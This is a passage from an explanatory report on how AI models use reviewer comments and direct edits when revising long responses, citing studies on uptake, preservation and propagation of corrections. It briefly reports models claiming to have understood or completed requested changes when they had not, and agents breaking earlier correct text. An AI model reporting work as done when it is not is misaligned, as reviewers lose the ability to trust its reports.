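Many tools turn each comment into a thread, where people or the model can reply, and let someone mark it as resolved. Orca keeps comments beside the code after a revision so that the reviewer can check the result, and it adds unresolved ones to the next batch. This automatically repeats any request the model did not act on. It also repeats requests the model has already carried out if the reviewer forgot to resolve them, and the model may then change a correct passage.

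VegaStack, a tool for publishing and discussing documents, instructs agents to resolve a comment thread once they have made the requested change. This saves the reviewer some clicks, but a resolved thread then shows only that the agent has reported the request as done.

Shirai's plugin offers a safer routine. The model replies "rewritten" in the thread, and a person checks the text before resolving the thread. The plugin then archives the thread and removes the brackets. If the file has changed since the panel last displayed the comment, the plugin does not edit the file, because it might overwrite the wrong words.

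Anthropic's tool has no comment threads and no way to mark a comment as resolved. This matters little with three comments, but a reviewer with thirty would need a separate list of those still unresolved.

### Several reviewers

Plannotator's *Comment and Reply in Workspaces* describes a shared version in which anyone who can edit the document can also resolve, rewrite or delete another person's opening comment. Deleting it removes all the replies and can't be undone. These permissions make it easy to clean up an absent colleague's comments, but a reviewer who likes a passage could also delete someone else's complaint about it before the model receives it. The software labels comments from agents with the name of the person they act for. It doesn't verify the names that guests enter.

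Reviewers may disagree, and the model needs to know the outcome. *Please Stop Sending Me Google Docs* (Dethlefsen, 2026) describes one approach in Delta, a program in which a team shares its conversations with an agent. Colleagues comment on a draft or a long reply, argue about it among themselves, and then send the whole discussion to the agent. Previously, Dethlefsen collected comments in Google Docs, copied them into a chat with the model, and pasted the new version back.

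Sending the whole discussion gives the model the reasons behind each request, which a hurried summary might leave out. It also gives the model every idea the group rejected. If one reviewer wants to cut the history, another wants to keep it, and they agree on two sentences, the model receives three different instructions for the same 200 words. Reviewers can prevent confusion by ending the thread with their decision, such as "keep two sentences of history, after the recommendation".

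## Whether the model acts on the comments

A model can receive a reviewer's comments intact and still not improve the text. It can do what the comments asked (uptake) but fail to leave correct text alone (preservation) or to correct other passages that depended on the error (propagation).

Suppose the reviewer of the bus briefing sends only one comment, attached to "$20,000", which reads "The trial report gives $12,000." The model might return any of these revisions:

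| Revision | Uptake | Preservation | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the sentence but keeps $20,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Changes the saving to $12,000 and nothing else | Yes | Yes | No, the payback period is still six years |
| Corrects the saving and everything that depends on it, but also shortens the opening and loses the size of the fleet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrects the saving, the payback period and the argument about the loan, and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |

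Uptake is the easiest to measure because researchers can check the revision against the comment. Measuring preservation requires a record of what was right before the revision, and measuring propagation requires knowing which passages depend on which. This may be why most experiments cover uptake and very few cover propagation.

### Correct feedback that models did not use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use feedback under nearly ideal conditions. A model answered a question that had one correct answer. If it got the answer wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. The second model had the correct answer and, for some questions, a worked solution. It had to leave the answer out of its explanation, and software masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, given all its earlier answers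 and the feedback.

The questions came from nine sets, including competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia and long multiplication. The researchers tested three Llama models from Meta and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which reasons at length before answering.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. For each problem set, the researchers estimated a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

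Explanations still helped substantially. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with them, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. For the two Claude models, the researchers used o4-mini to classify why questions remained unsolved. Depending on the question set, it attributed 63–100% of these failures to the model not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

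Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations:

- Familiarity with the topic, estimated from Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference.
- Questions that needed more reasoning steps were not noticeably more resistant to feedback.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so a common set of very hard questions wasn't to blame.
- Presenting the feedback as a conversation instead of one long prompt changed little.

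The models' confidence, however, did predict which answers would stay wrong. To measure it, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the identical ones, and calculated how widely they were spread:

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

*P*(*C*<sub>i</sub>) is the estimated probability of the answers in group *i*, so *H* is zero when all 50 answers agree. Feedback corrected almost none of the wrong answers when *H* was close to zero, and 40–80% of them at higher values. But the model gave these 50 answers with the feedback already in its prompt. If it repeats the same wrong answer 50 times despite the correction, *H* is zero, so *H* partly measures the failure it is supposed to explain.

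The researchers also asked the models whether they understood the feedback and would change their view. The models answered yes more than 95% of the time, including when their next answer was wrong again. A model's reply of "done" in a comment thread is therefore weak evidence that it made the change.

### Feedback that names the missing criteria

Models acted on feedback much more in *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) when they were told which criteria they had failed. The test has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 judged every answer against its checklist. In one condition, the model saw the criteria its last answer had failed, and in the other it had to improve its answer without feedback. The scores are the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

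| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

An answer counts only if it meets every criterion on the checklist, so the score of 98.4% also means that the final answers very rarely failed a criterion that an earlier version had met. The smallest model made far less use of the same kind of feedback.

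Further tests suggest that the models' main difficulty was finding the faults. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist but no advice on how to meet it, its score rose to 75.8%. When models received feedback on only half of the criteria, they acted on that half but still struggled with the rest. So if a reviewer points out only the wrong figure in the briefing, the model may not notice the missing winter caveat.

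These results look more favourable than those of Jiang and colleagues partly because the feedback revealed more of the answer. Jiang's second model was not allowed to reveal the answer, while Lee's checklists came largely from reference answers and were also used for grading. A comment such as "The trial report gives $12,000" resembles Lee's feedback because it contains the correction, whereas "This saving looks too high" is closer to Jiang's because the model still has to work out the right figure.

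### Revising with feedback or starting again

A model can also improve its result by trying again from scratch, so a fair test of feedback has to compare the two. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, do this with two measures. Pass@K is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *K* independent attempts. Seq@K is the share it solves within *K* attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. Both have the same formula:

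$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le t \le K} V_i(Y_{i,t})\right]$$

*N* is the number of tasks, *Y*<sub>i,t</sub> is attempt *t* at task *i*, and *V*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The maximum is 1 if any attempt passes, and 𝔼 is the average over the random variation in a model's output. For Pass@K, the model gets only the original prompt for each attempt. For Seq@K, it also gets every earlier attempt and the feedback on it.

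The researchers ran 16 models on seven sets of tasks, usually with five attempts. The tasks covered coding, health questions, research reports, complicated instructions, and reasoning with specialist knowledge. On the specialist tasks, independent attempts solved at most 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback.

A model's gain from extra independent attempts was almost unrelated to its gain from feedback (a correlation of −0.08 across 26 pairs of model and task set). On one set of coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 36% and 33% in five independent attempts. When given details of the failed tests, they solved 98% and 46%. Someone choosing a model to revise documents should test it on revision, because its unaided answers are a poor predictor of how well it will use comments.

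Yen and colleagues also examined 842 revisions from the coding, instruction and specialist tasks to see whether each one did what the feedback asked.

| Result | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met none of the requests | 186 | 22% |
| Met some, at least partly | 289 | 34% |
| Met all of them | 367 | 44% |

Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. Other revisions changed the wrong thing. GPT-5.2, acting as an adviser on side jobs, was instructed to decline unrelated questions, but it answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After being told of the mistake, it kept the argument about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to commissions.

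Revisions that met all the requests could still fail by breaking something that had been right. In another task, GPT-5.2 reviewed material for a podcast, and its review had to meet 18 requirements. The fourth attempt failed only one, to flag damaging generalisations about groups. The fifth attempt fixed that but broke a requirement that the third and fourth had met, because it proposed rewrites for content so problematic that the instructions forbade fixing it.

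No person reviewed the answers in any of these tests, and the feedback came from software tests, an LLM judge or a critic. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the 842 revisions, using a prompt that the researchers had developed from examples they had read themselves. A second Claude model agreed with its labels on 80% of a sample, but agreement was lower on the specialist tasks (a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.73 overall). The shares in the table are therefore approximate and would change with a different mix of tasks and models.

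### Critiques with and without the grading criteria

In another test, Yen and colleagues varied what the critic had to work with. Five models each attempted 30 specialist tasks. The researchers compared each first attempt with the best later one, counting the criteria that went from failed to met and those that went from met to failed.

| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired | Met criteria broken |
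|---|---|---|
| Nothing, a fresh attempt each time | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Its earlier attempts and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| A critique written without the grading criteria | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| A critique written with the grading criteria | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Uninformed critiques were no more useful than starting again. Informed critiques helped more, even for the three of the five models whose informed critiques consisted only of questions. Those models then met 70–75% of the criteria they had previously failed, compared with 31–44% after uninformed critiques, so the advantage didn't come from being more direct. But the informed critic had the same criteria as the judge, so the result shows that these critiques help a model satisfy that judge, not that readers with other standards would prefer the text.

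The rate at which revisions broke requirements was low, partly because the researchers counted only each model's best attempt. But if a text meets 17 requirements and a revision has an independent 2.1% chance of breaking each one, the revision has about a 30% chance of breaking at least one.

In some coding tasks, telling Sonnet 4.6 only that its attempt had "failed" raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, probably because a capable model can work out why a program fails. But a model can't work out from a bare verdict that a city has hard winters or that a reader wants the recommendation first.

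### Summaries of earlier attempts

Long drafts and comments fill up the model's input, so developers may want to replace them with a summary. Yen and colleagues compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model had its full earlier attempts or a summary of them.

| Tasks | Change in success with a summary |
|---|---|
| Health questions | −14.4 points |
| Research reports | −7.2 points |
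| Reasoning with specialist knowledge | −6.1 points |
| Complicated instructions | −0.5 points |
| Coding, two sets | +0.5 and +1.8 points |

Losses were larger on the tasks most like reviewing a long document, probably because a summary leaves out details that were already right and the model then has to produce them again. Yen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a better summary might lose less.

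### Preservation in long reports

The most direct evidence on long responses comes from *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which five deep research agents revised their own reports. The reports averaged about 4,500 tokens for most agents and about 9,500 for Perplexity. For each question, experts had listed what a good report should cover. The researchers' software picked a point the report had missed and turned it into a realistic user request. In other runs, the agent received a request to change the format, such as by adding a summary, or just an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it.

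An LLM judge gave the report a score *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point *c* on the list. The break rate is the share of points already covered, at least partly, that score lower after the revision:

$$\text{Break rate} = \frac{|\{c : s_{\text{before}}(c) > 0 \text{ and } s_{\text{after}}(c) < s_{\text{before}}(c)\}|}{|\{c : s_{\text{before}}(c) > 0\}|}$$

| Feedback | Requests met, range over the agents | Break rate, range over the agents |
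|---|---|---|
| One request about content | 90.2–93.6% | 23.5–38.6% |
| One request about format | 85.5–98.5% | 14.0–27.8% |
| "Reflect and revise" | – | 8.5–20.5% |

The agents usually made the changes users asked for but often damaged other parts of the report. After a request about content, four of the five agents produced reports that covered less overall than the originals. Some of the apparent damage may be noise, because a judge can score the same passage differently on two occasions. But noise is unlikely to explain why specific requests led to more damage than a general instruction to reflect.

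Over several rounds, the agents also undid earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent met 90% of the requests after the first revision, but by the fourth version of the report it met only 66% of all the requests made so far, even though the earlier ones were still in its input.

One likely cause is that some agents don't edit the existing report. According to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), LangChain's Open Deep Research repeats its whole cycle of planning, searching and writing after each round of feedback and rewrites the report from scratch. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this agent had the highest break rate after requests about content. However, they don't consider the causes fully understood yet, and they tested mostly small models.

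They also tried two remedies. Turning the request into a step-by-step editing plan cut the break rate of OpenAI's agent from 29.6% to 16.1%. Giving the revision to a separate model, chosen because it follows instructions well, cut it to 10.7%. But revision also reduced the share of cited claims that their sources supported, by 22 points without a remedy, 26 with the plan and 30 with the separate model.

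Damage also builds up over many rounds. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merging them. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is damage. The documents came from 52 professional fields and were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. On a similarity scale where 100 means undamaged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 94 to 97 after two instructions and 71 to 81 after 20.

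These instructions call for reorganising whole documents, so acting on a comment about a single figure should do less damage. The models did much better on Python code, which 17 of the 19 handled without loss. The four models tested with tools for reading, writing and running files scored an average of six points lower with them.

### Propagation to dependent passages

Few studies directly test whether a model carries an edit through to the other passages it affects. In *LEDGER*, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) built software that links each passage in a document to those it refers to, depends on, contains or resembles. When someone requests an edit, the software gives the model the target passage and the linked ones, then checks the document for inconsistencies. In 1,900 test edits with six models, average consistency was 76%, compared with 56% when the model received the whole document.

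The comparison is less favourable to the software than it looks. In the runs with the whole document, the model could change only the targeted section, so it could not correct a dependent passage elsewhere. The consistency checks covered cross-references, terminology and section numbering, so they would catch a reference to a section that no longer exists, but not a payback period still given as six years when it should now be ten.

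Automatically correcting dependent passages can also make answers worse. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a question-answering system that links each conclusion to the claims behind it and revises the conclusion when a claim changes. This step lowered the final answers' scores in five of six comparisons. With Claude Haiku 4.5, scores fell by more than four points on two of the three question sets. The step may lose more through wrong links or poor revisions of correct conclusions than it gains.

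Correcting only the dependent error doesn't solve the problem either. *FoE* (2026) examines errors in the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. When the researchers corrected a later error but left the earlier one that caused it, new errors kept appearing. When they corrected the earlier error, new errors appeared substantially more slowly. In the briefing, a reviewer who changes "six years" to "ten" but leaves the saving at $20,000 gives the model a wrong figure to use again in the next revision.

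### What this implies for comments and interfaces

None of these experiments used comments from people reviewing a long AI response, and real comments may be harder to follow. Chen and colleagues expect models to do worse with ambiguous or contradictory feedback, which people often give. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an evaluation of a system that turned human code reviewers' comments into changes. The system succeeded for at most 31% of the comments. The advice below is therefore inferred from automated tests, and nobody has shown that it improves the review of long documents.

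Reviewers should probably name the criterion the text fails and give the reason. "The opening is weak" is about as useful to the model as an uninformed critique. "A busy reader needs the recommendation in the first paragraph, so move it there" gives the standard the reviewer will use to judge the revision. Reviewers who know the right answer should include it, because models seem to use stated corrections more reliably than hints.

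When one error has caused another, the annotator should comment on the cause and list the known consequences, because models are better at making the changes a comment names than at finding what else must change. Sending several comments together may also help. Chen and colleagues found that the agents broke less of their reports when one message contained more requests, and still met most of the requests.

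An interface should show every change in a revision, including those far from any comment. It could also list unchanged passages that depend on a changed one, since these may now be outdated and a comparison of versions doesn't mark them. Given the results of automatic repair, it seems safer to show these passages to the reviewer than to let the software rewrite them without being asked.

The model should also receive the full earlier drafts and comments if they fit in its input. If a developer has to shorten this history, it is probably safest to cut text that nobody discussed and that the current draft still contains word for word. The comments take up little space, and the software can use them to check in every round that earlier corrections are still in place.

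## Editing the response directly instead of commenting on it

A reviewer who doesn't trust the model to act on a comment can edit the text directly. In the bus briefing, typing "$12,000" over "$20,000" guarantees that the figure is right. But the payback period in the last section doesn't change, so the reviewer has to rewrite that too or return the text to the model. With in-place feedback, which Choi and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, the reviewer returns the edited text without writing a comment.

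### Edit, prune and continue

The method has two stages. The reviewer first corrects the wrong words in the response and prunes it, which means deleting whatever depended on the error. The model then continues from the end of the remaining text, as if it had written the corrected version itself. In the notation of the review loop, the new version is

$$y_{t+1} = \tilde{y}_t + M(x, \tilde{y}_t)$$

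Here *ỹ*<sub>t</sub> is the edited and pruned response, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. The model's input contains no comments or old drafts, and its output is only the missing end of the response.

Choi and colleagues give an example from a set of maths problems. An investor puts $10,000 into a deposit for six months at 4% a year, with interest added twice a year, and then moves the money to a similar deposit at 5% for another six months. The model counted three interest payments in the first six months, when there is only one. The edit changed the number to one and deleted everything after it. The model then correctly calculated $10,200 after the first deposit and $10,455 after the second.

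In the briefing, the reviewer would correct the saving, delete the last section and let the model write a new one, leaving the paragraphs in between unchanged. But if the reviewer doesn't notice that the last section depends on the saving and deletes nothing, "six years" stays in the text. Continuation also adds text only at the end, so when a dependent passage is in the middle, the reviewer must either rewrite it by hand or delete it and everything after it.

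### The case for editing and its weak points

The argument for direct editing is that an error left in the conversation skews what the model writes next, that a model has to interpret a separate comment and find the passage it refers to, and that the reviewer knows the correct wording.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that errors in a model's earlier replies carry over into later ones. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 generated within 150 real conversations. It flagged 104 (14.3%) for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply, such as a false fact, a piece of code or an outdated reading of the task. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested, so the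 length of the conversation alone doesn't explain it.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) turns this into a general claim:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

*U*<sub>t</sub> stands for the user's messages so far and *A*<sub>t−1</sub> for the model's earlier answers. The inequality means that, on average, a model is less likely to be right when it can see its own earlier answers. That fits one of the tests by Huang and colleagues, in which a user revealed a maths problem piece by piece and removing the earlier answers partly restored accuracy. In the real conversations they studied, however, removing the earlier answers slightly lowered the quality of the replies. Someone revising a document also needs the existing text. In-place feedback keeps that text and removes the errors, but only those the reviewer has found.

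The model has to interpret comments, but anchoring each one to a passage already solves much of the problem of locating the text. Interpretation can also be useful, since a reviewer who writes "make this less abrupt" wants the model to find the words. Such requests aren't easy to write. *DimSteer* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to predict what a model could produce and to turn vague goals into instructions, and it argues that this is harder for style. However, someone who can't describe the tone they want may not be able to write it themselves.

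Reviewers often know that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it, which is the main difficulty with assuming that they know the correct wording. For instance, a reader may find an argument weak without having a better one. They can still delete the doubtful passage and let the model try again. Choi and colleagues tested something similar by comparing feedback that suggested a fix with feedback that only identified the error. The figures below are the shares of questions solved by the last round.

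| Questions and model | Comment, fix suggested | In place, fix suggested | Comment, error only | In place, error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen | 46.0% | 69.1% | 15.9% | 23.0% |
| GPQA, Gemma | 27.0% | 53.2% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma | 82.8% | 87.6% | 67.0% | 72.2% |

In-place feedback still outperformed commenting when the feedback contained no fix, but both methods did much worse than with one. For Qwen on GPQA, including a suggested fix raised the in-place score by 46 points, while editing beat commenting by only seven points when no fix was given. A reviewer's spare time is probably better spent finding the right answer than deciding whether to edit or comment.

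A reviewer's edit can also be wrong, and the model may be less likely to reject a wrong edit than a wrong comment. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when someone else presents them. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were able to correct the errors but mostly didn't start. The benchmark did not use reviewers' edits, but in-place feedback makes those edits part of the model's own output, where the models corrected fewer errors.

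### Tests with simulated reviewers

Choi and colleagues compared in-place feedback with ordinary comments on five sets of problems:

- MATH-hard, 500 difficult maths problems
- MMLU-Pro, 493 questions from many subjects
- GPQA, 126 graduate-level science questions
- LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks
- ZebraLogic, 573 logic puzzles

The main tests used three small open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B) and up to nine revisions. On the first four sets, GPT-5 mini had access to the correct answer and wrote a comment identifying the earliest serious error and suggesting a fix, without revealing the answer. For the logic puzzles, a program listed up to four wrong entries with their correct values. For in-place editing, GPT-5 mini then turned each comment into an edit and deleted text that might depend on the error.

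In-place feedback gave the best results on all five sets with all three models. To find out why, the researchers ran a third version with Qwen and Gemma on two of the sets. GPT-5 mini edited the response in the same way, but Qwen and Gemma received the edited text as an ordinary message after the full earlier conversation, with an instruction to continue.

| Questions and model | First answer | Comments | Edited text sent as a message | In place |
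|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen | 0.103 | 0.460 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| GPQA, Gemma | 0.056 | 0.270 | 0.516 | 0.532 |
| MATH-hard, Qwen | 0.550 | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.928 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma | 0.492 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.876 |

For Qwen on GPQA, these scores correspond to 58 questions solved with comments, 77 with the edited text sent as a message, and 87 with the model continuing from the edited text in place. Most of the benefit on GPQA came from having the correction already written into the text. On MATH-hard, Qwen gained nothing from the edited message, and all of its improvement came from continuing in place. Because the message also came with all the old drafts, the test can't separate the effect of continuing directly from the effect of removing those drafts.

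GPT-5 mini is also a stronger model than the ones it was helping, so when it rewrote a faulty step, it did some of the work that a comment would have left to the small model. A human expert would do the same, so this is a fair simulation of editing, but part of editing's advantage comes from that extra work. The scores are also cumulative, so a question presumably still counts as solved if a later revision gets it wrong.

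The advantage of editing in place was smaller with larger models, which follow comments better and solved more of the questions to begin with. After four revisions on GPQA, Gemma 3 27B reached 58.7% with in-place edits and 51.6% with comments, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 53.2% and 50.8%. In one test, on logic puzzles with only two corrections per round, the 70B model did slightly better with comments (49.2%) than with in-place edits (47.5%). Choi and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial models, and current ones may gain even less from in-place edits.

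The automated editor was unreliable too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 40.6% of the edits appropriate on MATH-hard and 53.9% on ZebraLogic. On the maths problems, the editor often applied only part of the comment (33.4%) or deleted sound reasoning (18.2%). On the puzzles, it left in place errors that depended on the corrected one in 39.9% of cases. Choi and colleagues expect human experts to edit more cleanly, which would make the method look better. That is plausible for the correction itself, but people also struggle to find every passage that depends on an error, especially in a long report.

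### Three ratios for one revision

The logic puzzles allowed the researchers to see what each revision got right and wrong. Each puzzle is a grid with a row for every house and a column for every attribute, such as the resident's name or favourite drink, and each cell has one correct value. Choi and colleagues compared the cells before and after each revision using three ratios:

$$\text{CPR} = \frac{\text{correct cells that stay correct}}{\text{cells correct before}}$$

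$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{cells named in the feedback and corrected}}{\text{cells named in the feedback}}$$

$$\text{CTRR} = \frac{\text{wrong cells not named but corrected}}{\text{wrong cells not named}}$$

Roughly, the correctness-preserving ratio measures whether correct answers are kept, the feedback acceptance ratio measures whether feedback is adopted, and the correction through reasoning ratio measures whether corrections spread to other answers. In this invented grid, the feedback gives the right names for houses 1 and 2 but doesn't mention drinks.

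| House | Correct solution | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eric, tea, chess | Alice, milk, chess | Eric, tea, chess |
| 2 | Alice, milk, music | Eric, tea, music | Alice, water, music |
| 3 | Peter, water, painting | Peter, water, painting | Peter, milk, painting |

The model kept four of the five cells that were correct before the revision but wrongly changed Peter's drink from water to milk, so CPR is 80%. It corrected both names, so FAR is 100%. It also corrected one of the two wrong drinks that were not mentioned, so CTRR is 50%. The total number of correct cells rose from five to seven, which doesn't show that the model introduced an error in Peter's drink.

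With comments, the small models kept more than 90% of the correct cells in every round, but they became less responsive as the conversation grew. FAR fell, most sharply in the later rounds, and CTRR eventually dropped below 10%. In-place feedback had a higher CTRR in every round and a higher FAR in the later ones. Some of the decline may have occurred because the cells still wrong after many rounds were the hard ones.

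The researchers repeated the comment runs with only the problem, the latest response and the latest comment, to test whether old drafts were the cause. Without the full history, the models preserved fewer correct cells, but Gemma and Llama corrected more cells that the feedback hadn't named. Old drafts apparently encourage a model to copy earlier text, whether or not it is correct. The advantage of in-place feedback in this experiment was in getting errors corrected, since with the two larger models it generally preserved fewer correct cells than comments did.

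This result may not apply to prose, because the model could overwrite any cell after an edit, whereas the text before the continuation in a briefing is fixed. The model can still contradict that text later.

### Authors revising summaries

Choi and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper in English. They chose papers they knew well, and Gemma 3 27B summarised a passage from each. Participants then revised the summaries using comments, using in-place feedback, and choosing freely between the two for each correction. The order varied, and each person covered up to three passages in 90 minutes.

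Participants rated each method from 1 to 10 on five points: the final summary, how well the model applied their feedback, how well it preserved what they liked, whether it improved things they hadn't mentioned, and fatigue. In-place feedback scored higher than comments on all five, with the largest difference on fatigue. Free choice scored highest on all five points.

These results are the opinions of 15 people who knew which method they were using, and nobody else judged the summaries. Participants wrote down their planned edits before starting, and the researchers advised them against vague, sweeping requests. Both choices suit a method that requires people to know what they want. The summaries were also much shorter than a full report.

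Participants complained that when they gave comments, the model repeated mistakes they had corrected, changed parts they hadn't asked about and undid earlier edits. Each revision was a new text, so they had to reread all of it to find these problems. With in-place feedback, they had to check only the part after the edit. Figures from the automated tests suggest how much reading this saves. In the last round on GPQA, Qwen wrote an average of 1,069 tokens after a comment and 192 after an edit.

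The difference grows with the length of the text. If the model rewrites a 7,000-word report after each of five rounds of comments, the reviewer has to read another 35,000 words. With five direct edits that each lead to 500 new words, the reviewer reads only 2,500. But the reduction depends on where the error is. If a wrong figure near the start affects the whole argument, the reviewer may have to delete most of the report, and the model will then write thousands of new words, which may contain new errors.

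Participants also liked comments for improving the summary's overall flow and for cases where they knew the direction but not the exact wording. They found in-place editing tedious when they wanted to remove many small things. When they could choose, they commonly restructured the summary with comments and then polished the details by editing, though some found it a small burden to choose a method for every correction.

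For the briefing, it would be safer to correct the figures first. If the model has already moved the recommendation and its "six years" to the top, deleting everything after the saving won't remove them. The reviewer could correct the saving, let the model rewrite the last section, and then leave a comment asking for a faster opening and a caveat about winter. The model may rewrite the whole text in response, so the reviewer would need to check the corrected figures again.

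### When the service can't continue from edited text

In-place feedback requires a service that accepts a partly written response and continues it. Choi and colleagues say that most commercial providers don't offer this. Most of the editing that chat products allow is of the user's own messages. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) reports that Gemini and Duck.ai let people edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any earlier one, which starts a new branch of the conversation.

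A reviewer can get around this by correcting the response in a text editor and sending it back as a message with an instruction to finish it. This is close to the third version Choi and colleagues tested, which clearly beat comments on GPQA but barely did on MATH-hard. Pasting the text into a new conversation would also remove the old drafts, although the researchers didn't test that.

Barry and Hines built an alternative in which the user describes a change and the model rewrites the entire conversation to match. For example, someone who asked about a country's economy in 2021 but meant 2022 can have the question and all later answers updated. In a study of 17 people, most of whom worked in technology, participants preferred this system to ordinary chat on all five measures, including ease of use and confidence that the chatbot would follow the new instructions. The system also cut the average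 length of example conversations from 581 tokens to 238.

The study did not test whether later answers were more accurate. The method also loses the main benefit of direct editing, because the user again has to describe the change and trust the model to leave everything else alone. If the conversation contained a long report, the user would have a lot of rewritten text to check.

### What professional writers change

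There may be no single right way to edit a response for style. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers trained in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Most were fiction, and the rest were essays, advice, and food and travel writing. The writers made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories that the researchers had developed from an earlier round of editing.

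| Category | Share of edits | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "Seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Split a long, tangled sentence |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | Delete an explanation the reader can infer |
| Cliché | 17% | Replace "a whirlpool of restless thoughts" with plain words |
| Purple prose, lack of detail, inconsistent tense | About 17% together | Simplify ornate language, add a concrete detail, or correct a verb |

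About 74% of the edits replaced text, 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added to it. The writers made much the same kinds of edits to text from all three models and rated the models' prose about equally.

The writers agreed only moderately on what to change. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. Two writers both deleted or replaced a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but one labeled it a cliché and the other unnecessary exposition.

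Twelve of the writers later ranked different versions of 200 paragraphs from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), without knowing who had edited them. They judged only paragraphs they hadn't seen before. The versions edited by writers had an average rank of 1.5, those edited by a model 1.99, and the originals 2.51. The writers' versions came first 65% of the time.

In half of the comparisons, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked, and in the other half it chose the passages itself. Its average rank was 1.99 in both cases. The writers' marks alone therefore made no measurable difference, and their advantage came from their rewriting. This supports editing over marking when the reviewer writes well. However, the judges had the same training as the editors and probably similar tastes, and a newer model might rewrite the marked passages better.

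Editing at this level took the writers about three hours for 25 paragraphs averaging 205 words each. At that rate, the 1,500-word briefing would take more than 50 minutes, longer than many people would spend on an internal document.

Even careful editing leaves much of the draft's style in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini, such as wedding vows and letters of apology, to match their own style. According to software that compares writing styles, the edits brought the drafts closer to the participants' unaided writing. But the edited texts still resembled the model's writing more than the participants' own, and they were more alike than texts people wrote alone. The participants still felt that the edited texts represented their style. For a transport briefing, this hardly matters as long as the facts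 are right. Someone who needs a text in their own voice may do better to write it themselves and ask the model for comments.

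## Training models on marked passages, comments and edits

To train a model on a review of the briefing on electric buses, a developer first has to convert the reviewer's marks, comments and edits into a form that a training procedure can use, such as a score, a text to imitate or a preference pair. The form the developer chooses determines how much of the reviewer's work the model can learn from.

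| Reviewer's record | What training uses | Applied to the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two responses | A preference pair | A draft with $12,000 beats one with $20,000, but only if the reviewer prefers it overall |
| Marked span with a label | A score for each passage | The sentence with "$20,000" gets a low score for accuracy |
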